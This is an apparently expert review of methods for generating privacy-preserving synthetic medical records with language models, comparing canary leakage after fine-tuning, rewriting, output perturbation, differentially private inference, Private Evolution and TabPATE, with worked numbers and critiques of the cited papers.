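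They started with 5,000 artificial patient records from Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories, so no model was likely to have seen the records before. They then added 100 canaries, each with an invented identity, the medical history of one of the artificial patients and an invented drug name, such as "Mabsartinib". They divided the canaries into five groups of 20 and included each canary 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on its group, for a total of 7,340 training records.

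The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, in six ways:

- directly on the records
- on records from which OpenAI's Privacy Filter had removed identifiers
- with Goldfish, a method that leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training objective
- on plain rewrites
- on privacy-aware rewrites
- with DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on training and adds noise, at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001

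The untrained models served as a baseline. To measure leakage, the researchers gave each model a canary's original record up to the invented drug, then compared the probability it assigned to that drug's name with those it assigned to 6,300 other invented names. The table shows how often the true drug had the highest probability. Random guessing would pick it about once in 6,300 tries.

| Method | Drug ranked first, Qwen3.5-4B | Drug ranked first, gpt-oss-20b |
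|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 86% | 73% |
| Identifiers removed | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 53% | 37% |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 0% | 0% |

Removing identifiers made almost no difference because a drug name isn't an identifier. In the one scrubbed record that the paper prints, the filter also left in the date of birth, which it should have found.

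Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 removed nearly all of the measured leakage. Models fine-tuned on the rewrites predicted new patient records, and the last drug in them, almost as well as models fine-tuned on the original records. Models trained with DP-SGD did much worse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that privacy-aware rewriting gives the best balance between privacy and usefulness of the methods they tested. This is a good result for someone who wants to train a useful model and can accept protection without proof.

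Stronger rewriters generally protected privacy better, and later versions of GPT-5 consistently leaked less than earlier ones. More reasoning time didn't steadily improve protection, although some reasoning was generally better than none. Summarising each record and then expanding the summary into a full record didn't reliably help either.

DP-SGD leaked less in this test than its guarantee allows. The guarantee of ε = 8 covers one training record, so for a patient whose record appears 64 times it weakens to ε = 512, which is too weak to limit leakage in practice. Yet the probability that the trained models would generate an invented drug stayed below one in 100 billion at every number of copies tested, the same as without fine-tuning.

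The clinic could add the rewriting instruction to the prompt that generates the synthetic letters, but the model would still receive every rare detail in every call. Alternatively, it could rewrite each letter first, check the results and put only the rewritten letters in the generation prompt. With 32 patients, a member of staff could compare every rewrite with its original, which would be impractical for 7,340 records.

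GPT-5.5 is a commercial model, so using it means sending the original letters to OpenAI. The clinic could run the small open rewriter on its own machine without sending them out, but in the Qwen test that model's rewrites left about five times as many drugs exposed as GPT-5.5's (24% against 5%).

### Limits of the rewriting result

The experiment measured leakage from models trained on the rewrites, not from the rewrites themselves. A partner who receives the rewritten letters can read them directly. The paper prints one canary in full, a letter about a 29-year-old woman with 29 entries on her problem list. GPT-5.5 changed her name, address and age and removed the invented drug, but the rewrite has a counterpart for all 29 entries, in the same order. They include pneumonia from COVID-19, heart disease, social isolation and two entries about a lost pregnancy. GPT-5.5 changed her heart bypass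 to a less invasive procedure and her criminal record to a "history of legal involvement".

This rewrite succeeds by the paper's measure because the drug is gone, but someone who knew the woman might still recognise her. An invented drug name is unusually easy to protect this way, since the rewriter is instructed to look for such oddities. Real patients are often identifiable by a combination of common facts, and a rewriter that checks each fact separately may leave all of them in. The 70% match rate after sanitising and paraphrasing in tests by Xin and colleagues shows how much such combinations can reveal, although their prompts didn't ask for fictional replacements.

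The instruction also conflicts with the clinic's purpose, because the rarest detail in each letter is the disease. Replacing the disease would make the letters useless to the partner, but keeping it would let anyone who recognises a patient learn the diagnosis. The clinic would have to tell the rewriter to keep the disease and change other details, and nobody has tested that version.

The measure of usefulness has a similar gap, because it tests how well a model predicts records in Synthea's format, not whether the medical facts are right. The small rewriter turned the woman's first-trimester miscarriage into an ectopic pregnancy, an error that would mislead a medical researcher but hardly affect the score. In the printed examples, the privacy-aware rewrites keep Synthea's format more closely than the plain ones do, which may partly explain why privacy-aware rewriting usually scored better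 on usefulness as well as privacy.

The paper's main charts average each method's ranks on two privacy measures and two usefulness measures. Ranks show which method did better but not by how much, and adding another method to the comparison can change them. The share of drugs ranked first is more informative, although it mixes canaries that appeared once with those that appeared 64 times. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen generated a drug it had seen once 16% of the time and one it had seen 64 times 99% of the time. For gpt-oss, the rate for a drug seen once was about one in 37,000.

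No attacker in the study adapted to the defence. One leakage test involved asking the model which drug a patient took, using the patient's original name. Privacy-aware rewriting replaces that name, so the test could miss a drug still linked to the fictional name. An attacker who knew about the rewriting would describe the patient by diagnoses instead.

The averages also don't show the worst cases. Among the 20 canaries that appeared 16 times, Qwen generated one drug 0.5% of the time after privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5. For the next most exposed canary, the probability was about one in 100 billion. The method gave the researchers no way to predict which canary it would fail to protect.

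Such failures are more likely for patients with more letters, who tend to be the sickest. If a rewriter overlooks an identifying detail once in 50 letters, a patient with one letter has a 2% risk that the detail survives, and a patient with 12 has a risk of about 22% that it survives in at least one of them.

A language model can help compare rewriters. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 compare each rewrite with its original and score its privacy. The average scores closely followed the measured leakage (a rank correlation of 0.89). This shows agreement about which rewriter is better overall, but not that GPT-5.6 would detect the one letter in which a rewriter failed. Its quality scores were misleading, because rewrites with higher scores tended to produce less capable models.

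### Altering the output

The last chance to reduce leakage is to change the numbers as the model generates them or afterwards. Ward and colleagues designed two such defences against LevAtt, their attack, which looks for copied digits.

The first, Digit Modifier, works on a finished table and changes each digit of a number x with probability

p_min + (p_max − p_min) · |x| / M

where M is the largest absolute value in the column, and p_min and p_max are limits that the user chooses. Larger numbers therefore change more often. This lowered the attack's AUC, but it damaged the data badly because it treats all digits alike. Changing the last digit of a glucose reading of 185.3 hardly matters, but changing the first could turn it into 285.3. In one test, the values clustered around 300 with little spread, so a change to the first digit put a value far outside the real range.

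The second, the Tendency-based Logit Processor, works during generation. At each step, it rescales the logits to a range from 0 to 1, raises each to the power 1/t, and converts them back to their original range. With t above 1, this moves the lower logits closer to the top one. Suppose the logits run from 0 to 20, the copied digit has a logit of 20, and another digit has 10. Without the processor, the copied digit is about 22,000 times as likely as the other. With t = 2, the other digit's logit rises to about 14.1, and the copied digit is only about 350 times as likely. Because the model generates each digit based on the ones before it, including any that were changed, it can keep the rest of the row consistent.

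This defence reduced the attack's AUC from as much as 0.79 to 0.55. At a 10% false-positive rate, the share of members it identified fell from 48% to under 12.5%. One measure of similarity between the real and synthetic tables hardly changed. But a prediction model trained on the synthetic data and tested on real records made larger errors with the defence than without it.

Ward and colleagues kept increasing t until their own attack scored below 0.55, so the result shows only that some setting defeats LevAtt with a moderate loss of data quality. It doesn't show how well the protected table would resist a different attack, such as one that compares values instead of digits. The researchers tested both defences only on RealTabFormer, a fine-tuned generator, with one simulated table and one real one. The clinic could use the logit method with an open model such as Llama, but not through an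 API that gives no control over the logits. The method's effect on numbers copied from a prompt is unknown.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence has a formal guarantee and that they didn't test attackers who know about the defence. Such an attack on Digit Modifier is easy to imagine. According to the paper's appendix, the method replaces a digit with the next one up, so 4 becomes 5 and 9 becomes 0. (The main text describes a random replacement instead.) An attacker who knows the appendix's rule can count a 5 in the synthetic table as a match for either a 4 or a 5 in a patient's record. Most of the copied digits would then match again, and the partner would still have the damaged data.

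## Differentially private generation token by token

DP inference gives a guarantee that holds even against an attacker who knows how it works, whereas such an attacker may be able to undo an informal protection. As in ordinary in-context generation, the model reads real records in its prompts and its weights stay the same. But each token depends on many prompts containing different records, and calibrated randomness hides what any one record contributed. This can work for a hospital that has tens of thousands of letters and needs a modest amount of text, but it works badly for the clinic with 32 patients.

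### The algorithm

Tang and colleagues designed their method to produce a handful of safe examples for the prompt of a live service, not a whole dataset. The algorithm writes one text for one label, such as "school" in a collection of encyclopedia articles. For each token, it goes through these steps:

1. Draw MN source records with that label at random.
2. Split them into M separate groups of N. Put each group in its own prompt, together with an instruction and the text written so far.
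3. Run the model on every prompt, which gives M probability distributions for the next token.
4. Run the model once more on a prompt with no records, and note the K most likely tokens. Set every other token's probability to zero in the M distributions, and rescale each distribution to sum to 1.
5. Add up the M distributions, then add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √2·σ to each of the K totals.
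6. Append the token with the highest noisy total to the text.

The algorithm then draws new records and repeats, until it produces an end marker or reaches the maximum length.

Step 4 is optional, and it doesn't increase the privacy loss because it uses no records. Ordinary top-k sampling has no finite epsilon because a patient's record can move a token across the cut-off, but here the cut-off doesn't depend on any patient. Choosing from 100 tokens instead of tens of thousands also makes the noise less likely to lift a wrong token to the top. The drawback is that words the model gives a low probability without the records can never appear, which could exclude the name of a rare disease unless the instruction mentions it.

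### How far one record can move the total

Each record is in only one of the M prompts, so adding or removing it changes only one distribution, say from p to q. The squared distance between the two is

‖p − q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² − 2 p·q ≤ 1 + 1 − 0 = 2

The squares of probabilities that sum to 1 can't add up to more than 1, and p·q can't be negative. The sum of the M distributions therefore changes by at most √2, a limit it reaches when p puts all its probability on one token and q puts all of it on another. This limit, called the sensitivity, doesn't depend on M, so adding prompts strengthens whatever the records have in common without giving any one record more influence.

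Suppose a hospital with 40,000 discharge letters uses the settings that Tang and colleagues chose for their encyclopedia data at ε = 1: M = 40, N = 2, K = 100 and σ = 0.63. The noise on each total has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.63, or 0.89. One of the 80 letters drawn is a canary about an invented lighthouse keeper, and the text so far is "The patient works as a". The algorithm can produce "lighthouse" only if it is among the 100 permitted tokens. If it is, the canary's prompt might give it a probability of 1. That raises the total for "lighthouse" by 1 and can lower another token's total by up to 1, so the canary's largest effect on the total for "lighthouse" is about the same size as the noise.

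When the other 39 prompts mostly agree, the canary has almost no chance of being picked. If each gives "nurse" a probability of 60%, the totals are 23.4 for "nurse" and 1 for "lighthouse", and the noise is far too small to close that gap. The canary is more likely to be picked when the other prompts disagree. If they spread their probability evenly over the 100 tokens, each token gets 0.39 from them, and "lighthouse" totals 1.39. With this much noise, the algorithm picks "lighthouse" about 10% of the time, compared with 1% if the canary's prompt also spread its probability evenly. This protection is weak, because the canary's prompt makes a single token ten times as likely.

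### Fresh draws and many tokens

The random draw provides most of the protection. Each letter has only an 80 in 40,000 (0.2%) chance of being in the prompts for a given token. The overall probability of "lighthouse" is therefore 0.998 × 1% + 0.002 × 10%, or 1.018%, so an attacker who sees the word learns almost nothing about the canary. The draw still has to stay secret, but the noise now also protects the people whose letters are drawn.

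If one step satisfies DP at ε for the records in the draw, and each record has a chance γ of being drawn, the step satisfies DP for the whole collection at

ε′ = ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

with delta also multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.002, an epsilon of 1 shrinks to 0.0034.

These small losses add up over the text. Tang and colleagues calculate the total numerically, which gives a tighter result than the advanced composition theorem, and get ε = 1 for up to 100 tokens. If the algorithm kept the same 80 letters in the prompts for all 100 tokens, the same noise would give an ε of about 190. It therefore draws letters again for every token, even though the model then has to process 40 new prompts each time. Texts with different labels use separate records, so their epsilons don't add up, but a second text with the same label uses more of the privacy budget.

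The guarantee is somewhat weaker than "ε = 1" suggests. Tang and colleagues set delta to one over the number of records, which is large enough that publishing one random record in full would also satisfy the guarantee. In their example for AGNews, a set of news articles, epsilon is 1 when delta is 0.0003 and rises to 1.9 when delta is 0.00003. They also chose M and N by comparing accuracy across settings, a use of the data that the stated epsilon doesn't cover. Their proof for Gaussian noise assumes that each record is included independently, but their code draws a fixed number of records. They consider the two approximately the same, which is plausible but unproven.

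### What the first experiments found

Tang and colleagues put four synthetic examples in a prompt and measured how accurately GPT-3 Babbage, a long-outdated OpenAI model, classified new texts. They also tested examples that the model generated from an instruction alone, which have an epsilon of 0 because they use no private data.

| Task | No examples | Invented examples | DP examples, ε = 1 | Best result without DP |
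|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, types of question | 35.4% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| DBPedia, encyclopedia topics | 30.4% | 60.4% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| AGNews, news topics | 47.9% | 68.0% | 64.1% | 69.3% |

On TREC and DBPedia, the privacy guarantee barely reduced accuracy. On AGNews, the invented examples did as well as the DP ones, so the real articles added no measurable benefit. The records helped even less with a stronger model, GPT-3 Davinci. On DBPedia, its accuracy was 90.4% with invented examples, compared with 87.2% with DP examples at ε = 4 and 88.9% with real ones. Tests of a DP method should therefore include text that the same model writes without any source records. Otherwise, the model's general knowledge can be mistaken for information preserved from the data.

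Four examples mainly need to show the model the format and the labels, and the printed samples do little more. The sample for "Athlete" defines an athlete as someone "physically fit and able to perform at a high level". A hospital that wants letters for medical research needs much more detail.

A simple membership attack did little better than chance when the prompt contained one DP example, with an AUC of 0.51 at every epsilon from 1 to 8, compared with 0.82 for one real example. Generating each token in the DBPedia runs took 41 model calls, and Tang and colleagues estimated that one example cost $0.45 with Babbage and $18.09 with Davinci.

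### Sampling instead of added noise

The 2024 paper *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* dropped the Gaussian noise. It samples each token from clipped, averaged logits, so the sampling itself serves as the DP mechanism. The method also keeps the same batch of records for a whole text instead of drawing a new batch for each token. Each record belongs to only one batch, so epsilon doesn't accumulate across batches.

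The method also saves privacy budget on tokens that don't depend on the private data. After "The patient was admitted to the", a model can predict "hospital" without seeing any patient's letter. At each step, the method makes a noisy comparison between the averaged prediction and one made without records. If they are close, it takes the token from the prediction made without records, and that token doesn't count towards the limit on private tokens. When Vinod and colleagues ran the method, about a quarter of the tokens came from the averaged prediction. The number isn't known in advance, so it's hard to say how much text can be generated within a given privacy budget.

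Vinod and colleagues also found that the method's proof doesn't match its code. The proof covers adding or removing a record and divides the summed logits by a number fixed in advance, but the code divides by the actual batch size, which depends on the data. They fixed this by defining neighbouring datasets differently, so that a blank replaces the record and the batch size stays the same. The mismatch is probably harmless in practice, but the published theorem didn't cover the published experiments.

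### Grouping similar records

Averaging predictions over unrelated records produces vague text. If one batch contains letters about broken hips, asthma and childbirth, the prompts will produce different predictions for most of the important words, and the output will fit none of the letters well. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using MAUVE, which scores how closely two collections of text match on a scale from 0 to 1. On Yelp reviews, the 2024 method scored 0.13 even with the privacy protection turned off, compared with 0.87 for a second sample of real reviews.

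Amin and colleagues' remedy is to put similar records in the same batch. Clustering the private records directly worked badly under DP because the noise grows with the number of dimensions used to represent a text. One algorithm, set to produce 500 clusters, found fewer than ten with more than one record. Amin and colleagues instead computed cluster centres from public encyclopedia articles and assigned each private record to the nearest centre. They then used noisy counts, at an epsilon of about 0.1, to keep only the centres with enough records.

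They also replaced the average with a median. Suppose five prompts give a token logits of 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1. Removing any one prompt, and with it one record, leaves the median at 5.0. With an average, the privacy analysis must always allow for the worst case, in which one prompt gives an extreme value. The table shows how each change affected results on AGNews. Accuracy is for a classifier trained on the synthetic articles and tested on real ones.

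| Version | MAUVE | Accuracy | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 0.156 | 70.4% | 10 |
| Different model version, two records per prompt | 0.633 | 85.1% | 10 |
| The same with clustering | 0.692 | 85.5% | 10 |
| The same with clustering and medians | 0.713 | 86.8% | 2.5, calculated afterwards |
| Real articles | 0.872 | 93.8% | No guarantee |

Most of the improvement came from the second row, which differed only in using a model without instruction training, a new prompt and a second record in each prompt. Clustering added a smaller but fairly consistent gain in MAUVE on all three datasets. The main comparison has no row for articles written without private data, so it can't show how much of the 0.713 depends on the private articles.

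The median method's epsilon of 2.5 is not comparable with the 10 above it, because the method calculates it after generation, from the real records and the generated text. A standard epsilon holds for every possible dataset and output, so a data holder can promise it before generating any text. The median method's epsilon could turn out to be 2 for one hospital and 20 for another. It also depends on the patients' records, and Vinod and colleagues warn that such figures are generally sensitive and need protection before release. A hospital can use the median method, but it shouldn't describe the result simply as "ε = 2.5".

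### Charging only for what a record adds

Vinod and colleagues reduced the cost by clipping something smaller. Most of a logit reflects grammar and general knowledge, which the model has without any patient's letter. Their method, InvisibleInk, first computes the logits φ_pub from a prompt with no records. For each of B records, it clips only the difference that the record makes, to between −C and C, and averages the results:

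φ̄ = φ_pub + (1/B) Σ clip_C(φ_i − φ_pub)

A record can change each averaged logit by at most C/B, where C is the clipping bound and B is the batch size. Because the clipped differences are mostly small, C can be around 1 instead of the 8 or 10 needed to clip whole logits, so a much smaller batch gives the same protection.

InvisibleInk also adapts top-k sampling to DP. It finds the k-th highest logit without using any records, lowers this cut-off by 2C/B and permits every token above it. The permitted set includes every token that any one clipped record could push into the top k, but reveals nothing about the records. Lowering the cut-off added only about ten tokens in the tests. Sampling from this set instead of the whole vocabulary improved MAUVE from 0.65 to 0.72 for one small model at ε = 10.

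For a text of up to T tokens at temperature τ, the privacy loss is

ρ = T·C² / (2B²τ²)

where ρ is a measure of privacy loss that adds up neatly over many steps. It converts to a standard guarantee of at most ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Vinod and colleagues generated texts of up to 500 tokens at ε = 10 and δ = 0.000001, which allows a ρ of about 1.35. One record can then change a token's weight in the softmax by no more than about 8% at each step. Unlike the 2024 method, this calculation needs only numbers that the hospital chooses in advance.

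In the main test, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, generated 1,000 synthetic discharge summaries based on letters from intensive care patients. When it generated summaries without any patients' letters, they had a MAUVE of 0.686.

| Method | Records per batch | MAUVE, ε = 1 | MAUVE, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvisibleInk | 7 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| InvisibleInk | 31 | 0.692 | 0.750 |
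| 2024 method | 127 | No usable text | 0.701 |

InvisibleInk did better than the 2024 method with about a sixteenth of the model calls. But at ε = 1, the real letters made no clear difference to the MAUVE score. At ε = 10, they raised it by between 0.03 and 0.06, so the hospital would be accepting a formally weak guarantee for a modest improvement over letters that contain no patient data.

When the privacy budget is tight, InvisibleInk's clipped differences shrink towards zero, and the model writes almost what it would have written without the records. The text stays fluent, so its quality is not evidence that it contains anything from the source data. The 2024 method produces gibberish in the same situation, which is less useful but harder to mistake for text that reflects the records.

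### Mixing in the public prediction

Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025) use a simpler mixture in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*. They clip and average the logits from s prompts that contain private records, clip the logits from a prompt that contains none, and take the midpoint of the two. This halves the largest effect one record can have, from c/s to c/(2s), where c is the clipping limit. They also keep the same records in the prompts for a whole text, so the model can process each prompt once and reuse the result for every token.

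At ε = 1, their examples raised the accuracy of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open Google model, on TREC from 28.4% with no examples to 63.0%. With the same model, the 2024 method reached 39.2% and the algorithm by Tang and colleagues 36.7%. Four real examples reached only 34.9%, so the synthetic examples can't have done so much better by preserving the real ones faithfully. They were probably clearer and more typical, perhaps because half of each prediction came from the model's general knowledge. The main comparison doesn't include examples invented without private data, so it is unknown how much the private records contributed.

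A test on film records in JSON is closer to what the clinic needs. At ε = 1, 81% of the new method's outputs had a valid structure, compared with 74% for the 2024 method. But the new method produced only about ten records per run, while the older one produced about 94, so they yielded roughly 8 and 70 valid records respectively. The older method was also sensitive to temperature, and raising it from 2 to 2.5 cut the share of valid records to 1.5%.

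The paper's formula for the total epsilon is

ε = c·√(2T ln(1/δ)) / (s·τ)

This is only the first term of the advanced composition theorem. For 100 tokens and δ = 0.00001, including the missing term raises a stated ε of 1 to just 1.04 and a stated ε of 8 to about 11. The omission is an error in the proof, but the stated figures still seem to be safe, because the tighter accounting that Vinod and colleagues use gives an ε of about 4.4 for the same settings as the stated 8.

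An attack using Enron emails recovered no addresses from the method's 15-token outputs at ε = 1, 4 or 8. A membership attack reached an AUC of 0.94 when the prompt contained real examples, but only 0.52, close to random guessing, when the method was used at ε = 4.

### Voting on labels for tables

For tables, Wahdany and colleagues avoid generating private values. Their method, TabPATE, splits the source records into separate groups and gives each group to a copy of TabPFN as context. It then creates new rows by drawing each column's value at random from its permitted range. Each copy predicts the row's label, for example "high risk" or "low risk", and the prediction counts as one vote, so one patient's record can change only one vote. TabPATE adds noise to the vote count and keeps a row only if enough copies agree.

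The result is a set of invented rows with labels, which the hospital can put in TabPFN's context to predict the risk for new patients. These predictions are post-processing, so the hospital can make any number of them without further privacy loss. But the rows are not a synthetic version of the hospital's table, and a partner couldn't use them to study how columns other than the label relate to one another. In the basic version, age and blood pressure are unrelated because the method draws them separately. An optional step uses part of the privacy budget for noisy statistics on each column, which makes the individual values more realistic but not their combinations.

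On five datasets with 748 to 5,404 records, TabPFN had a balanced accuracy of 76.7% with the real records in its context, compared with 50% for guessing. With TabPATE, it reached 71.2% at ε = 10 but only 55.6% at ε = 1. Predicting numbers was harder. Averaged over eight datasets at ε = 10, the error was 0.76 to 0.81 times the outcome's standard deviation, compared with 0.41 for the real records and about 1 for always predicting the average.

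TabPATE also reduced the AUC of the strongest passive attack on a table of credit applicants from about 0.76 to nearly 0.5. The guarantee assumes that the permitted ranges come from public knowledge. If the hospital took them from its own table, the upper limit for age would be the oldest patient's exact age, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

### How much text a collection can supply

The methods differ widely in how many records and model calls they need.

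| Method | Records behind each token | Model calls per token | Output in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, DBPedia | 80, drawn again each time | 41 | Four short examples per prompt |
| Amin and colleagues, ε = 10 | 128 | 64 | Enough articles to train a classifier |
| Amin and colleagues, ε = 3 | 512 | 256 | Enough articles to train a classifier |
| Vinod and colleagues | 7 to 31 | 8 to 32 | 1,000 summaries of up to 500 tokens |

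*SynBench*, the benchmark for DP text, leaves these methods out of its main comparison, arguing that privacy loss grows with every token and makes them impractical for generating large datasets. This is a fair description of the algorithm by Tang and colleagues, but less so of the later ones. When each record is used in only one batch, further batches don't increase epsilon, but the number of records limits how many texts can be generated. If each batch is used to generate one text, N records in batches of B yield at most N/B texts.

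That limit is still severe for the specialist collections in *SynBench*, which range from 620 to 10,301 records. With batches of 127 records, the smallest collection would yield four texts and the largest 81. With InvisibleInk's batches of seven, they would yield 88 and 1,471. The objection in *SynBench* therefore holds for the older methods on such data, and InvisibleInk partly resolves it at an epsilon near 10.

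EPSVec, a 2026 method that *SynBench* does test, removes the limit on how many texts can be generated. It computes a single direction in the model's internal activations that represents how the private texts differ from what the model would normally write. It adds noise to this direction once, then uses it to steer the model during generation. Everything after the noise is added is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee is the same for a million texts as for one.

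The quality of EPSVec's output was uneven. On the 620 discharge summaries, classifiers trained on its output at ε = 4 scored 11% to 17% on F1, a measure of accuracy, while always guessing the most common labels scored 53%. At the stricter ε = 0.5, the classifiers scored 54% to 59%. On a set of cancer research abstracts, EPSVec did better than most of the other DP methods but far worse than real data. Private Evolution, which never puts the records in a prompt, also avoids adding privacy loss with each token.

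### Why 32 records are too few

The clinic has only 32 records, so it can't draw 80. It could put each patient in a separate prompt and use all 32 prompts for every token, but then no patient is ever left out at random, so the noise has to provide all the protection. For one text of 100 tokens at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each total needs a standard deviation of about 53. Even if the model gave the same token a probability of 1 under all 32 prompts, that token's total would be only 32, so the algorithm would pick from the permitted tokens almost at random.

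At ε = 8, the standard deviation falls to about 8.5. With 100 permitted tokens, the noise would still cause a different token to be chosen about one time in eight, even when every prompt agreed. These figures are for a single text. The clinic's 1,000 rows come to about 30,000 tokens, which would require about 17 times as much noise.

InvisibleInk would give the clinic readable letters, but only four if the patients are split into batches of seven, or one if all 32 are used together. At ε = 1 and the 500-token limit from the tests, one patient can change a token's weight by less than 1% at each step. Even if all 32 patients' letters pointed to the same word, they could raise its weight by only about 31%, so the generated letter would come almost entirely from the model's general knowledge. At ε = 10, the 32 patients could together multiply the weight by about ten, enough for features that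 nearly all of them share to appear, but the proven protection for each patient would be close to meaningless.

No method removes this conflict, because DP has to hide any one patient's influence on the output, and one patient is 3% of the clinic's data but 0.0025% of a collection of 40,000. The clinic can add facts to the instruction that don't come from its patients, such as a textbook description of the disease, without weakening their privacy. For such a small group, most of the useful content would have to come from these outside facts.

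### What the model's host can see

The guarantee covers only the released text. Every method in this section except Private Evolution runs the model on unaltered records, so whoever hosts the model can read them. Tang and colleagues state that the model must be trusted, and Vinod and colleagues assume the same of whoever combines the predictions. A hospital that sent its 40 prompts per token to an outside company would reveal far more to that company than the DP text reveals to anyone else. The raw predictions are also unprotected, so the hospital should not keep them in logs that others can read.

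These methods give a hospital a reason to run the model itself, because they need the model's probabilities or logits for many possible tokens, and commercial services often don't provide them. Tang and colleagues used the 100 most likely tokens from OpenAI's API, but Bhusal and colleagues report that only the top five are now available. An open model on the hospital's own hardware provides the values for every token and keeps the records in the hospital. Tang and colleagues suggest using such a model to write the DP examples, then giving only those examples to a stronger commercial model, so that the commercial provider never receives a real record.

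## Differential privacy with the records kept out of the prompt

Unlike DP inference, Private Evolution never shows the real records to whoever runs the model. The model generates candidate records from general knowledge, the hospital compares them with its real records on its own computer, and only noisy results of that comparison affect the model's next input. A simpler approach gives the model noisy statistics. A third approach starts from summaries of individual records, and its privacy guarantee is much narrower than its description suggests.

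### One round of Private Evolution

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 discharge letters. It asks a commercial model for 100 invented letters, using a prompt that contains only public information, such as the type of ward. It then repeats these steps:

1. A small model on the hospital's own computer converts every real letter and every candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
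2. For each real letter, a program finds the closest candidate and adds one to that candidate's count. Researchers call this a vote.
3. The program adds independent Gaussian noise to each of the 100 counts.
4. It keeps the 20 candidates with the highest noisy counts. (Some versions draw candidates at random instead, in proportion to the noisy counts.)
5. The hospital sends the winners to the commercial model and asks for five variations of each, which become the next 100 candidates.

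The commercial model never receives a real letter, so it has none to copy. After the first prompt, everything its provider receives depends on the real letters only through the noisy counts. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the guarantee covers the provider's complete log of prompts as well as the finished synthetic letters. The hospital has to compute the embeddings itself, because sending the real letters to an outside embedding service would reveal all of them.

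Researchers introduced the method in 2023 for images. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft and Apple have adopted it.

### How little one patient changes the counts

Each letter has one vote, so the 100 counts add up to 1,000 and average 10. Replacing one patient's letter with another's lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so an unusual letter about a lighthouse keeper has no more influence on the counts than a routine one about a broken hip.

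McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, set the standard deviation of the noise on each count, over T rounds, at

σ = 2√(T · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The table applies this formula to the hospital, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 in total across all rounds. The last column assumes that 80 of the 100 candidates are not the closest match for any letter, and gives the expected highest noisy count among those 80.

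| Rounds | Noise on each count | Highest noisy count among 80 candidates with no votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 5 | 15 | 37 |
| 10 | 22 | 53 |

Suppose the hospital runs five rounds and 120 letters about broken hips have the same closest candidate. That candidate's noisy count will usually fall between 90 and 150, so it survives whether or not any one of those patients is in the data. One patient matters slightly more when the count is near the cutoff. If a candidate needs a noisy count of 20 to survive, a vote that raises its true count from 19 to 20 raises its chance of surviving from 47% to 50%.

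The same noise hides small groups. A candidate that matches ten real patients will often get a lower noisy count than one that matches nobody, because the highest noisy count among the 80 empty candidates is about 37. More records solve this problem because they raise the real counts without raising the noise. With 40,000 letters and the same 100 candidates, the average count is 400 and the noise is still 15. The clinic's 32 patients have only 32 votes in total, fewer than the roughly 37 that an empty candidate can get from noise alone.

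Each extra round uses more of the privacy budget because it consults the real letters again. To stay within ε = 1, five rounds need √5 times as much noise on each count as one round does. If the hospital kept the noise at 6.9 in all five rounds, each round would satisfy ε = 1 separately, and simple addition would give a total of ε = 5. After the last round, the hospital can ask for as many further variations of the winners as it likes without using more of the budget.

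### Results for text

Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which Private Evolution generated text up to 66 times faster than methods that train a model with differential privacy. On a collection of academic peer reviews, classifiers trained on its output were also more accurate when it used strong commercial models. Ponomareva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DP fine-tuning gives the best synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power. These findings are compatible because outsiders usually can't run DP fine-tuning on a commercial model, and a better model can make up for a weaker method.

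Private Evolution's first set of candidates is written without private data, so it can serve as the baseline in a test of the method. If the final letters are no closer to the real ones than those candidates were, the hospital has gained nothing from using its privacy budget.

### Whether a language model helps with tables

Private Evolution needs to measure which candidate is closest. Text has ready-made embeddings for this, but table rows have no standard equivalent. In *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?*, Swanberg, McKenna and colleagues (2025) built a distance from the questions the synthetic table would have to answer, such as how many rows have a given combination of values. They then ran Private Evolution on New York taxi trips, with Google's early Gemini 1.0 Pro model as the generator.

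The synthetic table moved steadily closer to the real one without noise, but with noise the method did worse than two very simple alternatives. One adds noise to the distribution of each column and then draws every column independently, which ignores relations between columns. The other adds noise directly to the answers to the chosen questions and produces no synthetic table. One round worked best, because the harm from the extra noise in further rounds outweighed their benefit.

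In another experiment, Swanberg and colleagues used Gemini only once, to generate 131,000 rows from the column names and data types of a census table, without any private data. They then supplied these rows as the "public data" that some established DP algorithms can use. One of these combinations had the lowest error of all the methods they tested, but the same algorithm did just as well with uniformly random rows, because it relied on the private data and hardly used the public rows. The values in each column of Gemini's rows were fairly realistic, but the relationships between columns were generally wrong.

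Gemini 1.0 Pro is several generations old, and a current model may know more about how such columns relate. A test of that claim would still need the comparison with random rows, because without it Swanberg and colleagues would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, June 2026) introduced Tab-PE, a newer version for tables that uses no language model. It starts from random rows. To make a variation, it adds a little noise to each number and occasionally replaces a category with a random one, and these changes get smaller in later rounds. As before, each real row votes for the closest candidate, here compared across all columns. Everything runs on an ordinary processor, so the hospital sends nothing to anyone.

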